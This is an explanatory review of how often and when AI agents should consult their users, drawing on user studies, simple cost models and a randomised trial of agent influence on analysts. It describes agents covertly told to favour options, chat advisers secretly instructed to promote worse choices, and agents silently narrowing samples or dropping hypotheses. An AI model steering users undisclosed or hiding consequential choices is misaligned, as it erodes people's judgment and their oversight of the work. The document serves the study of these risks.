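Researchers who use AI agents say they want to be consulted about choices that could change their findings, and they have trouble reconstructing those choices after a long run. But users who are consulted may still defer to the agent. In a randomised trial published in October 2026, analysts followed their agent's suggestion in 86% of the main analytical decisions, even though a coin flip had determined each suggestion.

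### Opening questions or a shared plan

Deep-research products, which search the web and write a report on what they find, mostly consult the user at the start. Some ask a few questions about the user's goals. Google's Deep Research proposes a plan and can write a new one if the user asks for changes. The agent then works alone until the report is finished.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cocoa* that separating planning from the work so strictly can lead to poor results, because researchers often need to change a plan after seeing what the first steps produce. Suppose someone asks for a report on whether banning phones in schools improves grades. The agent can ask at the start which age group matters, but it may find only after searching that most of the studies measure bullying instead of grades, and then need to ask how to proceed.

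Their alternative, Cocoa, puts the agent inside the document where a researcher keeps project notes. The agent proposes a list of steps, and the researcher can edit them, add more and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. In one example, the agent finishes three steps of a literature summary and asks for guidance on the fourth. Before the agent continues, the researcher can add a paper it missed or go back and repeat a step.

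In a lab study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant and about as easy to use. In a week-long study with seven people, participants valued being able to divide the steps explicitly between themselves and the agent. Both studies were small, and neither compared Cocoa with a product that asks its questions and then works alone. Working from a shared plan also takes attention. Feng and colleagues note that users in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment found it mentally demanding to get involved while the assistant worked.

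*Collaborative Gym* (2024) used a better design for measuring preferences, in which the same people tried two ways of working. It recruited people who had a trip to plan, data to analyse or a literature survey to write. In one part of the study, participants took turns with an agent, then did a similar task without fixed turns, and rated the result and their satisfaction after each task. But the session without fixed turns always came second, so practice could have affected its ratings.

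There seems to be no comparable experiment on the questions that deep-research products ask before they start work. The closest is Zheng and colleagues' study of a chat assistant. People in that study liked answering two questions before getting a result, but they then checked the result less.

Scientists say they want more than a few questions at the start. Ai2, the research institute whose staff helped build Cocoa, interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Many were glad to hand over tedious work such as processing large datasets and writing code. But they also wanted to verify the work, which can mean checking which sources the agent left out and whether it followed the requested method. One early-career biologist chose to limit their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach. More check-ins wouldn't have helped, because the biologist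 wanted to do the work themselves.

### Understanding a run after it ends

In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily described what happens when they leave an agent alone. They said their runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and that they all needed at least half an hour afterwards to understand what the agent had done.

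| Field | Typical run | Time to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and neuroscience | 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| Retina neuroscience | 1–4 hours | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| AI systems | 1–8 hours | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Systems neuroscience | 2–8 hours | 2 hours or more |
| Computational neuroscience | 4 to over 19 hours | 2 hours or more |

The person with the shortest runs spent more time understanding them than the agent spent working, so an uninterrupted run can postpone the need for a user's attention without removing it.

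Written plans didn't prevent this, because they set the overall task but left the agent to choose which directions to pursue, which hypotheses to prioritise and how to resolve ambiguities. One interviewee saw the agent drop promising hypotheses without explanation. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found a coding error that affected the result.

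All 12 users said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they couldn't. One became less willing to hand over long tasks after being "bit hard" by a decision they hadn't seen. So telling these users about decisions makes them more willing to accept longer runs.

Telling users about every decision would be too much, though. Suh and colleagues also had 14 researchers review finished runs on topics the participants had chosen. The runs averaged 84 minutes, and in each the agent postponed or ruled out about 28 options. If it had asked about each one, it would have stopped about every three minutes. One participant wanted "certain checkpoints where important decisions are going to be made", which seems more realistic.

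Each participant reviewed one run in an ordinary chat workspace and another in Atlas, which draws the run as a tree, including the paths the agent didn't take. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, although the chat log contained the same paths. A record of decisions evidently helps little if people can't find the important ones. The study measured how well participants felt they understood the runs, but didn't test whether they judged the work more accurately.

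One of the 12 interviewees, whose agent sometimes laid out the options with reasons, reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, or the interviewee may have accepted whatever came first. To find out which, researchers would have to randomly vary which option the agent recommends and see whether the person's choice changes with it.

### A trial with randomly assigned suggestions

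In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran this test for Anthropic. They recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something had. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to expand or end a subsidised advice service for farms. The board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3–4%.

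The analysts had to make four analytical decisions and a final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare their results, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much their results changed over time |
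| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant and each decision, the agent received hidden instructions to favour one option, chosen by coin flip. It had to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. Participants didn't know about the instructions or the coin flips.

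Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it (86 − 14). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its suggestion determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and the coin flip matched that choice half the time.

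The researchers registered four effects to test.

| What the agent's suggestion affected | Size of effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether analysts abandoned a position they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether the recommendation conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

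The last two could be due to chance, by the usual threshold of 0.05. They are also harder to detect, because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation.

The agent may still have had a large indirect influence on the recommendation. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations from only the options the agent had favoured in the four earlier decisions, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because choices about what to measure and which farms to count can move an estimate above or below the board's target.

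### Who the analysts thought had decided

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These accounts may be true, since a person who hears a good argument and agrees with it can reasonably call the conclusion their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't distinguish the analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along. But the analysts' explanations showed little about how much the agent had affected their choices.

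The order in which the agent and the analyst gave their views probably mattered. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent more often gave them a first opinion than changed an existing one. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analysts switched 60% of the time.

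IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI didn't reliably change how much the agent influenced participants, though a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest difference.

Expertise may help more when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work closely, even if that meant finishing less. An expert looking for errors could catch an invalid method, but wouldn't object to yield per hectare, because using it isn't an error.

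### How far the trial applies

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. Unlike a normal agent, this one had instructions to argue for one side. The study used only one task, with made-up data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. An agricultural economist who had spent years arguing about how to measure farm productivity would probably be harder to sway. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

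But ordinary agents do have leanings. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a leaning, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Its users would usually hear the same side of the argument, even though nobody planned it.

The trial also points to a problem with measuring users' control by counting check-ins. The count measures how often users had an opportunity to decide, which can be very different from how much they decided. Suppose the agent explains why it favours yield per hectare and asks whether to go ahead, and the analyst says yes. A usage log would record a planning question that the user answered, and Anthropic's classification of coding sessions might count this as a planning decision by the user. The log would look the same if the agent had favoured yield relative to costs and the analyst had said yes to that.

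The way an agent asks could matter as much as whether it asks. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner thinks users can get some of the same benefit by giving the agent standing instructions to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial didn't test any of these approaches. Many analysts in it gave up positions they had already taken, so asking for the user's view first may not be enough if the agent then argues against it.

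### Does it matter if both options are reasonable?

Following the agent's suggestion may have done these analysts very little harm, since both options were defensible and someone with no view of their own loses nothing obvious by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The agent also seems to have helped with the rest of the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. The researchers didn't assign people to these two groups at random, so the agent may not explain the whole difference, but the gap in flaws is very large.

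Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the farm task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them. If so, the 86% would look more like a sensible use of effort than a failure of judgment.

This reply works well for a single decision between options that lead to the same result. In the trial, the options often led to different results, since the four choices largely predicted whether the service would survive. Yield per hectare and yield relative to costs also measure different things. A farmer who pays for fertiliser might care more about the second, and the cooperative presumably hired an analyst to think about that.

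The problem also grows when many people use the same agent. Suppose ten teams each choose independently between two equally popular options. At least nine would choose the same option about 2% of the time. If all ten used agents that leaned towards the same option, and each team followed that leaning 86% of the time, at least nine would agree about 58% of the time. Readers could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Lasser makes the similar point that small influences on individual decisions can add up in large organisations.

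The reply also assumes that the suggestion is reasonable, and users may not notice when it isn't. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial or emotional decisions. Two of the three advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. These were chat advisers designed to mislead, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often agents give bad advice, but it does suggest that user satisfaction isn't good evidence that advice is sound.

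An agent could often work out for itself whether to consult the user about a choice. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which an agent can run quickly. If all 16 support expanding the service, the analyst can safely accept the agent's suggestions and read about the alternatives in a footnote. If the answer depends on whether large farms count for more than small ones, the agent should show the analyst both results before recommending either.

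## How often should an agent check in if each interruption has a price?

An agent should check in less often when interruptions are more disruptive, and more often when mistakes are frequent or serious. In the simple model below, an agent that goes wrong in 2% of its steps should check in about every 17 steps. In a user test of a more detailed model, checks along the way saved time compared with a single check at the end, and most participants preferred them. But the participants had nothing else to do while they waited, and interruptions are probably more disruptive for people who are doing other work or running several agents.

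### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an agent pauses every k steps so the user can check its work. Each check takes c seconds. Each step has a small probability p of going wrong, and a mistake spoils every later step until the next check. Redoing a step makes the user wait r seconds.

Checking once every k steps adds c/k seconds per step. A mistake can happen anywhere between two checks, so on average it spoils about half of the k steps, which take rk/2 seconds to redo. Since a share p of steps go wrong, mistakes add prk/2 seconds per step.

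Cost per step = c/k + prk/2

As k grows, the user spends less time on checks and more on redone work. The total is lowest where the two costs are equal:

Best k = √(2c/(pr))

| | Cost of a check (c) | Cost of redoing a step (r) | Chance of a mistake (p) | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 2% | 17 steps |
| Fewer mistakes | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.5% | 35 steps |
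| Costlier mistakes | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 2% | 9 steps |
| Cheaper checks | 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 2% | 12 steps |

Because the formula takes a square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes should work only twice as long between checks. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since checking at twice or half the optimal rate raises the combined loss from interruptions and mistakes by only 25%.

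### When a mistake can't be undone

The formula assumes that the agent can redo bad work. Before an irreversible action, such as emailing customers, the agent has to ask first, and asking pays only if

probability of harm × loss × chance that the user notices > cost of asking

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage that takes up three hours of the user's time. The expected loss is 10.8 seconds, and a permission prompt takes 5 seconds to answer. If the user notices 90% of harmful requests, each prompt prevents an average loss of 9.7 seconds, so asking saves time overall. If the user notices 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the planted command, each prompt prevents an average loss of only 1.5 seconds. The user has to notice more than about 46% of harmful requests for the prompt to save more time than it takes.

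An agent can improve these odds by asking only about riskier actions. If the chance of harm is 1 in 100, a prompt saves even the inattentive user almost 15 seconds.

A second model that reviews actions first has the opposite effect. If it blocks 89% of the harmful ones, as Claude Code's auto mode did with the planted command, the expected loss from the rest is 1.2 seconds. A 5-second prompt would then take more time than it saved, even if the user noticed every harmful request. If a harmful action lost the user 40 hours instead of three, the prompt would save time for anyone who noticed at least a third of the remaining harmful requests. Some harms, such as leaking a patient's records, don't convert sensibly into hours.

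### A test with real users

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed model of the same tradeoff. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When a result was wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants didn't want to check every step either, and one said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself."

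The model therefore includes the time it takes to find a mistake. It also allows some steps to be riskier or slower than others, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks that takes the least time. It makes four main assumptions:

- The result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well enough to jump straight to the mistake.
- A mistake affects the steps that follow it.
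- A user who checks always notices if something has gone wrong.

The last assumption is too optimistic. Participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of the 40 trials in the researchers' preliminary study, and people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects.

The simple formula comes close to the detailed model if r also includes the time to inspect a step. In one of the researchers' image-editing examples, 9% of steps go wrong, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing it takes 10. The formula gives a check about every four steps, and the detailed model gives the same answer for a long task. If 1% of steps go wrong, the formula gives a check about every 12 steps. For a 16-step task at that error rate, the researchers calculated that the agent should check in only at the end.

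Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent carried out three kinds of task, each in 8 to 16 steps: filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks placed according to the model and once with a single check at the end.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Checks along the way saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each check was also 38% quicker because there was less to review.

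Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred checks along the way, and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

The test probably overstates how much time the checks would save. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, but at the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none. In a run without mistakes, extra checks only add time. The error rates also came from 2025 agents, and better agents need fewer checks.

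The preference result may not apply to people who do other work while the agent runs. Participants were there to supervise the agent, so a check never took them away from anything else. The agent's working time made up 78% of the average task, so much of the time saved was time participants would otherwise have spent waiting. A developer who answers email while the agent works would save less time and might find the same checks much more annoying.

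### Does it matter when the agent interrupts?

According to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of interruption research, the idea that interruptions are less disruptive at some stages of a task dates to a 1986 argument by Miyata and Norman, which two later studies supported. Three recent experiments on interruptions by AI programming assistants suggest that timing matters, but that what the assistant offers and how often may matter just as much.

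In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students write small programs with three versions of an assistant. One version waited for requests, while the other two could also step in unasked. The assistant stepped in 398 times. Students used the help in 53% of cases, ignored or didn't notice it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%.

Students welcomed help most when they had just finished something. They responded to about two thirds of offers made after they ran their program and 73% of offers made after they changed several lines at once. Offers made when students had stopped typing worked less well, because the students were often thinking. An agent that treats a pause in typing as a break may therefore interrupt at a bad moment.

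Pu and colleagues also report that the largest share of disruptions, 33%, happened while students were writing new code. This stage accounted for 38% of all interactions, so its disruption rate was about average. A student whose program has just failed usually wants help, and debugging accounted for only 7% of disruptions despite making up 26% of interactions.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a field study of professionals, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*. They added an assistant to a JetBrains code editor, and 15 developers used it for five days of their normal work. The assistant offered advice on code quality at three points.

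| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Accepted | Dismissed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed code | 155 | 52% | not reported | not reported |
| After the developer wrote an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% | not reported |

"Accepted" here means only that the developer opened the suggestions. Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers are more open to help at natural breaks, such as after a commit, than in the middle of a task. Offers prompted by unclear requests complicate this conclusion, because they also came mid-task and developers accepted them nearly as often as offers after commits. Developers who had just rejected an AI edit may have been tired of the AI's suggestions, whatever the timing. One said that offers at that point felt "like advertisement". The sample was also small,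 and the number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth.

How often the assistant makes suggestions matters too. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that also made suggestions unasked. Two of these waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and 80% of the students who tried one and 90% of those who tried the other preferred it to the ordinary assistant. The third waited five seconds and showed more suggestions at a time, and only 47% of the students who tried it preferred it.

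All three assistants helped students complete 12% to 18% more of the work, with the most persistent one at the low end. People can therefore dislike an assistant that makes them more productive. Chen and colleagues also removed some of the instructions that guided the persistent assistant's suggestions, so worse suggestions may explain part of the drop.

All three experiments tested offers of help rather than requests for it. The programmers were doing the work themselves and could ignore an offer with little consequence. But if a user ignores an agent's question, such as whether a discount applies before or after shipping, the agent has to wait or guess. The unclear requests in Kuo and colleagues' study come closest to a clarifying question, but the assistant still offered suggestions rather than waiting for an answer.

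Pu and colleagues' assistant sometimes asked for confirmation before acting. Students appreciated the chance to approve or stop its actions, but they did not like having to confirm trivial changes such as renaming a variable.

The burden of switching attention probably does carry over to requests. If waiting for a natural break halved the burden of a check, the best interval in the starting case would shrink from 17 steps to 12. Users might tolerate more questions if the agent timed them better. *Intelligent Notification Systems* describes a compromise called "bounded deferral", in which the system holds an alert while the user is busy but delivers it after a set time even if the user is still busy. An agent could do the same with a question and work on something else in the meantime.

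### One person, many agents

Finding a good moment to interrupt someone gets harder when several agents need the same person. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's own staff and concluded that human attention now limits how much agents can produce. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents wrote.

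News and forum accounts of the study differ on how long the agents wait for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that this waiting causes 80% of session delays. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, makes the much stronger claim that it takes up about 80% of interactive session time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, describes the agents as spending more time waiting than working, which fits the Korean figure better.

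An agent may wait a long time because its user is in a meeting, so long waits don't show that agents ask too often. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent idle may do little harm, while a person who keeps switching between agents may do all of their work worse.

In the simple model, a few agents are enough to take up all of one person's attention. Suppose each step takes the agent 10 seconds. In the starting case, the agent works for almost three minutes and then needs 30 seconds of its user's time. Someone who did nothing but answer checks could keep up with six agents. With twelve, each round of checks would take six minutes, and every agent would spend over half that time waiting for or undergoing a check.

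The user could check less often, which may be sensible even if the agents are no more reliable. Someone with other work to do loses little while an agent redoes a step. If redoing a step takes up one second of the user's time instead of ten, the best interval between checks rises from 17 steps to 55. So people who run many agents may leave them alone for longer without trusting them more. Most Codex users run one agent at a time, so they have less reason to wait longer between checks.

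People who check less often also have more to review each time, and may review it less well. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks. Anthropic's employees have responded partly by building tools to keep track of their agents. According to the Korean summary, the share of this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%.

### What the model predicts about users

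Under the model, experience with the tool could lead users to check either more or less often. A user who has seen an agent do well should expect fewer mistakes and check less often. But practice also makes checks quicker, which is a reason to check more often.

The usage data fit the first effect better, since experienced Claude Code users turn off permission prompts more often. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that the number of actions Claude took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20. If checking and redoing work took as much effort as before, doubling the interval would be ideal only if the error rate had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. The study didn't measure that effort, so it can't show whether staff checked too little, too much or about the right amount.

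**Subject expertise** also has opposing effects on how often an agent should check in. Experts give clearer instructions, which should prevent mistakes and so reduce the need for check-ins, but they can check the work faster, so each check-in takes less of their time. The model can therefore fit both Anthropic's finding that agents do more per prompt for experts and Huang and colleagues' finding that experienced developers review nearly every change, so neither finding tests it.

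The prediction is clearer for prompts before irreversible actions, which should be worth more to people who can recognise a bad request. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed silent defects 17% of the time and advanced programmers 57%. If they noticed harmful commands at the same rates, a 5-second prompt in the three-hour example would save beginners an average of 1.8 seconds and advanced programmers 6.2, so only the advanced group would save more time than the prompt takes. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same planted harmful command.

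An agent should check in more often when the stakes are higher. If mistakes do four times as much harm, the time between check-ins should halve. This fits what people say they want. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted check-ins before critical changes, and some of Zhou and colleagues' participants wanted more checks on important tasks. But people can misjudge where checks are needed. Many in Zhou and colleagues' study considered the shopping task trivial, although its steps had the highest error rate of the three tasks.

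Developers of safety-critical systems reported looking less closely at the actions they approve, so what people do in practice is less clear. A company could test the prediction by randomly varying how often its agent checks in about minor and serious mistakes, and recording the total time users spend and how many turn the checks off.
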